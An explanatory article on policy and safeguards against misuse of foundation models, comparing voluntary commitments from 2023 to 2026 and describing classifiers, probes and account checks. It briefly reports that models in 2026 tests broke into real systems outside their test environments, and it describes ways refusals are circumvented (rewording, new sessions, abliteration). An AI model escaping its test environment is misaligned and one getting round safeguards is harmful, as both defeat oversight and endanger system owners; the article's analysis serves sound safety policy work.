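# Securing foundation models against misuse: safeguards, testing and self-regulation

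## What it means to secure a foundation model against misuse

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many image generators, and the agents that write software with little supervision. European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models. Securing a foundation model against misuse means making it hard for people to deliberately use it for harm, such as breaking into computer systems, developing weapons, committing fraud or making sexual images of real people. Governments have mostly pursued this aim by asking developers for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them.

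### Weights and access

The safeguards a developer can promise depend on who holds the model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to correct the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

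Some developers keep the weights on their own servers or a partner's. Users of such a hosted model send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call on the model. Because every request arrives at machines under the developer's control, the developer can screen it, withhold the answer, close the account or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer of an open-weight model can shape it before release, but afterwards cannot see what people do with it or take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, describes such models as having "no undo button".

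Safeguards also differ in whether they are part of the model or the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that behavior when its weights are copied, although someone who has the weights can try to train it away. Filters in the surrounding software are not copied with the weights.

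The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that downloadable models trailed hosted ones by four to eight months. A capability that one company protects with safeguards on its servers may therefore be available without them within a year.

### What counts as misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It defines misuse risk as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and measures it by both the probability and the size of the harm. Some policy texts call misuse "abuse". "Dual-use" here refers to abilities that serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes.

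The definition depends on a person's intention, so it excludes accidents. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the patient may be seriously harmed, but nobody has misused the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies such cases as malfunctions and has a separate category for systemic risks, which arise from widespread use of AI across societies and economies.

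A model can also act against its developer's wishes. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. This was not misuse, because the testers were not trying to harm the owners of those systems. But one test can be relevant to both problems, since the ability to break into networks matters whether a criminal directs the model or the model acts against its developer's wishes.

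### The main kinds of misuse

Policy texts mostly name the same misuses: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, and sexual imagery of real people, including children. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The most recent evidence comes from cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how criminals connect a model to software that security professionals developed for red-teaming, which means simulating attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The model looks for flaws in everything a target exposes to the internet and tries to exploit them in quick succession. The criminals use cheap open-weight models or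 get API access from illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and others had their systems fully compromised.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, gave Johnson an example. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a common weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a database. This is still misuse because a person chose the victim, even though the agent worked out the method. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no reports of a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The closest case it cited was an intrusion, disclosed by a developer in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attacker in Loui's example contributed little beyond the name of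 the target, but his account covers only the break-in.

On 5 December the FBI also warned that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors that include government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) cites ARTEX, an automated framework for probing systems, as one example of a broader shift. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence; a Trump administration executive order tells agencies to use the new term, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner also noted that the bureau named no targeted agencies or culprits and announced no arrests. The warning agrees with the British account but offers no way to measure the scale of the problem.

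The public evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes mainly from tests of what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that one recent model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several major developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, as the developers had not shown that the models gave such help.

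Fraud needs far less skill. Criminals clone a person's voice from recordings and use it to telephone a relative or an employee. In documented incidents, executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors. The same review cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Nobody knows how common the crime is, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it.

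The data on AI-generated sexual imagery are somewhat better. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Most of the apps that "undress" people in photographs explicitly target women. Better detection of fakes would help only to a limited extent, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

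*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), drawing on incident records the OECD collected up to the end of August 2026, places misuse and crime among the risks that are already more pronounced in practice. However, incident records are a poor basis for estimating rates, because they omit incidents that victims don't report and a rising count may partly reflect increased attention.

### Marginal risk

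Criminals hacked, forged and defrauded long before foundation models existed, so what matters for policy is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do without it. If attackers make *N* attempts in a year, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a success does damage *d* on average, then the expected annual harm is *N* × *p* × *d*. A model's marginal risk is the difference between this product with the model and without it.

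The autumn attacks show why all three terms need watching. The NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They also found that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which raises *N*. Someone who looked only for novel attacks might miss this and conclude that the marginal risk was close to zero. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the officials saw, so defenders still largely control *p*, and the added harm falls mostly on organisations that neglect the basics.

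Experiments can measure part of the difference directly. The UK AI Security Institute had people without scientific training write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. One group used frontier models and another had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if a hypothetical 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about 54 percent with AI, not 94. The effect is large, but it concerns only the written protocol. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment and do delicate work by hand, and controls on those materials may affect the final risk more than anything a developer does.

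Much of the disagreement about marginal risk stems from the choice of baseline. A new hosted model may add considerable risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an open-weight model from the previous spring. Both comparisons are legitimate, but if every developer compares its model with rivals' latest releases, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing.

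It is also hard to establish whether AI is causing a rise in attacks. Reports of attacks can increase because AI helps attackers or because defenders have become better at noticing them. On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun that September. Its officials point to specific tools in the incidents they handled. This is better evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

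### Four tasks

To counter misuse, developers can limit what the model can do, block harmful use of the abilities it has, protect the weights from theft, and detect and respond to the abuse that gets through.

Developers can limit a model's abilities by leaving biological sequence data or known images of child sexual abuse out of its training data, or by trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training. They can also delay a model whose risks they cannot manage. Limiting abilities protects both hosted and open-weight models, because users cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. But legitimate users lose those abilities too. For example, people repairing software need the same skill at finding flaws as people exploiting it.

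Blocking leaves the ability in place but is meant to keep it from people who would misuse it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and reserve the riskiest features for vetted customers. These measures are often brittle. Training a model to decline a request may achieve little if the user can reword it, and Loui observed that when older open-weight models resisted, attackers could open a new session and try again.

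Protecting a hosted model's weights matters because the developer's filters and account checks don't apply to a stolen copy, which makes it close to an open-weight model. The work resembles ordinary security for valuable secrets and includes hardening servers, giving few employees access, and using cloud providers that meet the same standard.

Developers plan detection and response on the assumption that some misuse will succeed. They watch for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts, repair the safeguards that failed and warn other companies. The illegal resellers described by the NCSC complicate this, because the account a developer sees may belong to the reseller rather than the attacker. Developers of open-weight models have no central traffic to watch, so they depend on hosting platforms, researchers and victims to tell them about misuse.

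### From a company's promise to law

Using a model to commit fraud or a break-in is already a crime in most countries, as it would be with any other tool. The rules discussed here apply instead to the developer, who intends no harm but decides which safeguards to build. These rules vary in who writes them, who checks compliance and what happens when a developer breaks them.

Under full self-regulation, a company sets its own danger thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results. Several leading developers publish a frontier safety policy, which describes how they will test their strongest models and what safeguards they will apply at given levels of danger. Anthropic applied a stricter tier of its policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. After running its own tests, it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons-related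 abilities.

Codes of conduct are written outside any single company. The G7 countries have one for AI developers, and companies have made joint commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. A common text makes it easier to compare companies and notice when one falls short, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to inspect or punish them.

Under co-regulation, industry helps write the detailed rules and a public authority enforces them. This draws on developers' understanding of the techniques, which change faster than legislatures can amend statutes, but it risks letting developers draft rules they already meet.

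Law with penalties is the most binding arrangement. A legislature imposes the duty, and a regulator or court can demand information, order changes or levy fines even if the company never promised anything. Law can also be combined with self-regulation. For example, a statute may require a company to publish its own safety policy and penalise the company for breaking it.

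## What the voluntary commitments promise

Since 2023, governments have drafted or brokered a series of texts in which AI developers promise to act responsibly. Later texts reuse parts of earlier ones, but the texts differ in which companies they cover, what those companies must do about misuse, what evidence the companies must give outsiders, and what happens when a company breaks its promises.

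### A duty to publish a model card

In autumn 2023, the European Union's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and disagreed about how to treat foundation models. That November, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) as a non-paper, an informal document that lets governments suggest a position without formally adopting it. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They expected the codes to ensure transparency, a flow of information between developers and the businesses that build on their models, and "the security of the foundation models against abuse".

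"Mandatory self-regulation" had a narrow meaning. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Developers' own best practices would largely determine what went on it. The only mandatory element the three governments named was "defining model cards and making them available for each foundation model".

The requirements for the card itself were loose. It had to "address some level of transparency and security", which a single sentence might do. It also had to explain how the model works, what it can do and where it falls short. The governments' examples were things that companies already published: the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and "red-teaming for security assessment". Because red-teaming was only an example,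 a developer that skipped it could argue that its card was still complete.

Suppose a developer's red team discovers that anyone can get working malware from a model by rewording the request. The developer meets the mandatory requirement if it reports this on the card, even if it releases the model unchanged. A competitor that fixes the same flaw but publishes no card does not meet the requirement.

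Enforcement would also have focused on transparency. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that infringed the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. Bad publicity would have been the only immediate consequence, because "no sanctions would be applied initially". Penalties could follow an observation period of unstated length, but only if developers repeatedly breached transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches after others had reported them. Governments would then analyse the failures and assess the impact of penalties, after which a sanction system "could" follow. A developer that met the transparency requirements would not have triggered this process, even if its model remained easy to misuse.

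No clause in the non-paper requires a developer to fix a weakness. The codes of conduct might have contained such a duty, since the governments suggested basing them on principles the G7 had just agreed on, which call for repairs. But the sanctions passage covers only breaches "concerning transparency requirements", so no sanction would have enforced it.

The governments started with disclosure because they wanted European developers to be able to compete, because they held that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and because in 2023 there was no agreed standard for how resistant to misuse a model should be. A model card can help a bank choose between two models for its customer service. It helps the bank's customers much less if a fraudster uses a third model to clone their relatives' voices, because the customers did not choose that model.

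Under the proposal, every foundation model would have needed a model card, because the three governments rejected a two-tier system with heavier duties for the most capable models. The EU eventually adopted binding duties for developers instead. The American commitments, made the same year as the proposal, had a narrower scope that left a lot out.

### Promises to test, share and guard

The White House obtained more specific promises in July 2023, four months before the non-paper, when Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Inflection and Meta accepted the eight commitments listed in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). President Biden and Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of the first four companies in May. At those companies' request, the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices, according to its *Voluntary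 Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The introduction to the July text gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release. It defines that duty as testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and publishing the results. A company could do all of this and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous. The numbered commitments have the same weakness, because they mostly specify activities and rarely outcomes.

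The red-teaming commitment is the most detailed. Companies promised internal and external testing for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release within scope. They would give "significant attention" to whether a model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws. According to the commitment, cyber abilities also have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Testers would also examine what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical equipment. The commitment does not specify how long testing should last, what result counts as a failure or who decides whether to release the model anyway. The companies also promised to advance research on making models harder to misuse.

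The promise to share information is weaker than its heading suggests. Companies would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly commit only to establishing or joining a forum for developing common standards, which "can facilitate" such sharing. Four of the signatories founded such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, within a week. Membership does not oblige a company to tell anyone about a particular attack, even when the same technique would work on a competitor's model.

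The companies agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft by treating them as core intellectual property. They would give access only to staff whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. These measures are concrete, but the insider-threat program only has to match the protection each company already gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company with poor security could meet that standard without protecting its weights well. The commitment also covers only unreleased weights, so companies remain free to publish them. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 three days before the White House announced the commitments.

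Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They could offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of problems "such as unsafe behaviors", or add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. The second option is easier to meet, since a traditional program may pay for a flaw that exposes customer data but not for a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin. Under either option, companies made no promise to respond to reports or to do so within a set time.

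A fifth commitment concerns fraud and fake imagery. Companies would develop watermarks or provenance data (information attached to a file about its origin) for audio and visual content their systems generate, and offer tools for checking whether an item came from their system. These measures could help a newspaper verify a recording, but not someone who receives a phone call in a cloned voice and has no chance to check it. A label also does little for the victim of a fabricated intimate image.

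In the July text, most of these promises apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the best-known models on the market were exempt. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September 2023. Their terms, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead apply these promises to models more powerful than the "current most advanced model" each company has produced.

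The July text covers a new model if it is more capable overall than the strongest model anyone has released, while the September text covers it if it is more capable overall than the strongest model the company itself has produced. The later version is much stricter for a company behind the leaders. For example, if the strongest released model scores 100 on an imaginary scale, the company's own strongest model scores 60 and its new model scores 80, only the September text applies. Under the July terms, most of the companies that joined in September would have promised almost nothing about their next models.

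For a leading company, the change can have the opposite effect, because the September text refers to models a company has "produced" and not only to those it has released. If the company has an internal model that scores 120 and releases another that scores 110, the July text would cover the released model as long as it is stronger than anything else on the market. The September text would not cover it, because the company has already produced a stronger model.

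The word "current" is also ambiguous in both versions. If it refers to the day a company signed, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since 2023. If it refers to the day of each release, they cover only models that set a new record, and a company may release any number of smaller, cheaper models without testing them under the commitments. The attacks of autumn 2026, which used cheap models, suggest that such models could be good enough for writing fraudulent messages or probing badly maintained servers.

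The September text also adds qualifications. Companies need to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for an image generator, which has little need for radiological weapons testing, but the developer decides what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, so a confidentiality clause with a customer could give them a reason not to share what happened on that customer's account.

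Companies owe the same evidence under both versions. For each significant new release in scope, they must publish a report on the safety evaluations they ran, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold results about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help others repeat it, but it lets companies decide how much the public learns about the most serious risks.

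Neither version of the commitments names anyone to check compliance or sets out consequences for breaking them. The commitments were to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the July introduction called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Apple accepted them a year later, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

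### Promises to repair and to stop

The G7 countries added a promise to fix problems. On 30 October 2023, their leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, both negotiated in the Hiroshima process. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the 11 principles as a blueprint for promoting safety and trustworthiness.

Much of the code follows the White House commitments, including its calls for red-teaming, public reports, protection of weights and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. But its first action also asks developers to mitigate the risks and vulnerabilities that testing reveals. Under the second, they should monitor systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse, and address what they find. The code also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents. A few weeks later, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes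 of conduct based on the Hiroshima principles. The text they drew on asked developers to fix the problems they found, but their proposal made only model cards mandatory.

Under the code, developers should take "appropriate" measures in proportion to the risk, but it does not specify how serious a weakness must be before they have to act, or how soon. The G7 governments called on all organisations developing advanced AI systems to follow the code, but companies did not sign it when it appeared. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme in which companies can answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes them easier to compare, but companies describe their own practices and may decline to take part.

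In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance how much danger from a model is too much. Red-teaming a model and reporting the results does not settle that question. Each company would define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one. If its safeguards could not bring the risk back down, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

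This is the strongest promise in any of the texts because it describes when a company must give up a product. The signatories came from more countries than those at the White House. They included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

The Seoul text leaves companies to identify the severe risks and set the thresholds, although it suggests consulting governments and other trusted bodies. A company that chooses a high threshold can therefore keep its promise while accepting more danger than a cautious competitor. Companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they apply the frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.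 They would share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or ignores its own framework.

Companies produced frontier safety policies, most of which set conditional rules. The company picks a threat, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and defines the threshold of ability at which a model would become dangerous. It tests its models for that ability at intervals, often with a margin so that it can act before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add specified protections, usually safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the weights, before it releases the model or continues development. Executives decide whether the protections are sufficient, sometimes with advice from an internal safety group or outside experts.

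The choice of baseline can completely change an assessment of marginal risk. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta, in its February 2025 framework, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. OpenAI's baseline stays fixed, so a competitor's release does not make OpenAI's model look safer. Under Meta's test, a model that only matched the dangerous abilities of something people could already download would arguably enable nothing unique.

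The policies also leave out most everyday misuse. OpenAI's framework concerned severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Using a cloned voice to steal two million dollars falls far below that level, as does making sexual images of a classmate. Meta was a partial exception, since its list of catastrophic outcomes included fraud and scams large enough to cause widespread economic damage. Companies deal with smaller cases mainly through their terms of use and the filters on their services, which they can change more freely and which the Seoul commitments on thresholds do not cover.

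Some policies contain explicit exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can use another's model, but such an exception can let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. A company can also rewrite its policy without anyone else's agreement.

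### Auditors and boards

The next major American text shifted attention from testing models to supervising the companies' own controls. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published it on Truth Social as one page of text and a page of signatures. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading companies, which is probably the same document as the accord. Londono called it a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

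The accord consists mainly of four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
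2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company remedies the problems it has identified.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups, oversees them, and ensures that the company remedies identified problems.

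Banks and other large firms organise risk management in much the same way. The people who run a process control its risks, others check the controls, and both report to the board. This arrangement addresses a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which did not require anyone with authority to read a team's test report. A committee that receives an auditor's findings cannot easily claim ignorance later. Unlike the non-paper or the 2023 commitments, the accord twice calls on companies to fix the problems they find.

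It offers much less on misuse. The first layer names the most dangerous fields and calls for monitoring, but it does not list safeguards such as filters, customer checks or a process for closing accounts. Mascellino does not list fraud or sexual imagery among the risks. The phrase about hacking "in unintended ways" probably refers to models that break into systems without anyone asking them to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The phrase could in principle also cover a criminal who directs a model at a hospital, since the developer did not intend that use.

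The duty to remedy "identified issues" also depends on what a company chooses to identify. If a company checks for help with chemical weapons but not for voice cloning, no auditor will find an unresolved problem with voice cloning. An auditor asked whether the controls work as intended may confirm that they do without asking whether they cover enough risks. The usefulness of an audit therefore depends heavily on who selects the auditor and how much access the auditor gets, which the four layers do not specify.

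Under the accord, internal teams and auditors report to the company's board committee, and Mascellino's account includes no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. The accord promises less disclosure than the 2023 commitments, which included a public report for each significant new model. A board may receive more candid information than the public would, but directors owe their duties chiefly to the company and its shareholders, and most victims of misuse are neither shareholders nor customers.

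The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Unlike most constitutions, the accord has no courts or other institutions to enforce it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the text allows for the measures to become laws or regulations later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

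The list of signatories is short. Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the White House commitments in 2023, are not on it. Mistral and the Chinese developers are also absent, and someone refused by an American service could use their open-weight models instead.

### Open weights and shared evaluations

Leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed another text six weeks later, on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the American accord. The United States did not sign, and neither did Germany or Italy, which had written the 2023 non-paper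 with France.

The declaration deals with misuse more directly than the accord. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a particular focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] domains". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If they do so, outsiders could compare one company's safeguards with another's. Under earlier texts, each company chose its own tests and how to report them.

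Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could say that it is following its existing arrangements.

The wording on open-weight models is weaker, with developers agreeing only to "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove or circumvent safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. The text mentions abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern a model relies on to refuse requests and edits the weights to suppress it. No earlier text discussed here names this problem, and the signatures of Mistral, which publishes models, and Hugging Face, the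 main site from which people download them, are significant. But acknowledging a risk does not commit a developer to test whether its safeguards survive such editing, or to withhold a model when they don't.

The promise of a shutdown mechanism has a similar limit. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The promise does not cover downloaded copies, which are outside that control.

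Incident reporting remains at an earlier stage. The signatories committed in general terms to share information and give early warning, but in the detailed passage they "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" for serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for companies to report an attack and name no office to receive the report. Governments made a more definite promise to offer whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

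The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This could prove more demanding than any of the commitments above. It brings the declaration close to co-regulation in countries that have such standards, but elsewhere signatories have nothing to comply with yet. The declaration itself sets no penalties in either case.

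The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are much more general. King Charles III convened AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with participants in confidential talks. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, none of which mentions misuse. The closest are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and the statement that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". A developer could cite either to support almost any decision about safeguards.

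Each heading comes with "practical implications", as Politico, quoted by Thesis9, called them. According to Thesis9, these include a right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, and particular protection for children and vulnerable adults against manipulation by AI. The protection against manipulation is somewhat relevant to misuse, because a fraudster might use a chatbot to manipulate an elderly person, but it would apply equally to a company whose own product was manipulative.

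It is unclear whether any company is formally bound by the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies that had participants in the work. News reports, including LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), called some of them signatories, but Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the principles carry no list of signatories. The foundation's stated aim was to offer values and limits against which people might judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Journalists and campaigners can quote the principles at companies that helped to write them, but the headings contain almost nothing for measuring whether a company has done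 enough against misuse.

### The texts compared

The table's last column covers only consequences stated in the texts themselves. Other laws may still apply to a company that breaks a public promise.

| Text | Who makes the promise | What they must do about misuse | Evidence they owe | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-paper by Italy, France and Germany, November 2023 (a proposal) | Every developer of a foundation model | Publish a model card that addresses "some level" of security | The card, with red-teaming as one example of its contents | Publicity; sanctions possible later for repeated, uncorrected breaches of transparency requirements |
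| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | Companies that signed, mostly for models stronger than the industry's best (July) or their own best (September) | Red-team models, join a forum, guard unreleased weights, reward reports of flaws | A public report on each significant new model in scope | None |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Any developer of advanced AI that chooses to follow it | Test models, mitigate the flaws found, monitor for misuse after release | Public reports; an optional OECD questionnaire since 2025 | None |
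| Seoul commitments, May 2024, and the frontier safety policies that followed | 16 companies at first | Set thresholds for severe risks, add safeguards, and hold back a model if they fail | A published framework; more detail for trusted bodies "as appropriate" | None |
| White House accord, September 2026, as Mascellino reported it | Six companies | Monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks; remedy identified problems | Internal and external audit reports to a board committee | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
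| Paris Declaration, November 2026, published by the Government of the Netherlands | Nine companies and nine governments | Help build a common framework for evaluating models and reducing dangerous misuse; acknowledge the risk that people remove safeguards | Capabilities, limits and known risks; non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026, published by the Ditchley Foundation | Unclear: the foundation names participants, not signatories | Nothing specific in the ten headings | None specified in the ten headings | None |

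## Safeguards on hosted models

Most of the commitments leave developers to choose their own safeguards. Suppose a man opens an account with an AI company and asks its model to find a way into a hospital's patient records. The company can check who he is, filter his request, train the model to refuse such requests and filter the answer. It can also look for patterns of misuse across his account and, if it finds any, close the account, report him and fix the weakness he used. Each of these safeguards relies on different information and obstructs some honest customers.

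NIST's guidance on misuse (AI 800-1), published as a second draft for comment in January 2025, addresses all of these layers. The fifth of its seven objectives covers safeguards that a developer should have in place before release, and the sixth covers monitoring and response afterwards. NIST warns that safeguards vary widely in how well they work, and advises developers to gather evidence that a safeguard is effective before they rely on it.

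### The customer

Before a user sends a request, the company hosting the model may ask for an email address, phone number or payment card, and it may ask a business what it plans to build. It then decides whether to open the account and which models and features to allow. NIST suggests reserving especially risky versions or features for lower-risk users and for settings that are easier to monitor.

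A company learns from an identity check who a customer claims to be, but not what he intends. A man who wants to hack a hospital may have a valid card and no criminal record, and so look the same as a contractor the hospital has hired to test its defences. If he buys access through an illegal reseller, the company never sees his details. Stricter checks would stop more people like him, but they would also require millions of honest users to hand over identity documents for ordinary uses such as homework help, and would shut out people who have none.

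### The request

An input classifier scores each request as it arrives. Developers train the classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text and choose a threshold. If a request scores above the threshold, the system blocks it or sends it for a closer check. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

A developer can have a second language model judge every request, but this could double the cost of running a service if the second model is about as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Their team at Google DeepMind instead developed probes, which are small classifiers that work from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little work. The team's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much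 as language models doing the same job.

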